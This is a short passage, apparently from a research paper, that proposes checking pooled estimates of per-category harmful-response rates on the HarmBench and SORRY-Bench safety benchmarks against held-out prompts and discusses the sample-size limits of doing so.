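None of them reports picking out the worst category and checking its estimated rate on fresh prompts. Evaluators could do this with existing data by drawing ten prompts from each HarmBench category, estimating the rates with and without pooling, and comparing the estimates for the worst category with the model's results on the remaining prompts. Herlihy and colleagues used a similar design for groups of hospital patients. HarmBench has results for 81 models, so the test could be repeated many times. However, seven categories are few for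 learning a prior, and the general harm category would have only 12 prompts left for the check. SORRY-Bench has more categories but only ten prompts in each, so it would have none left for the check.
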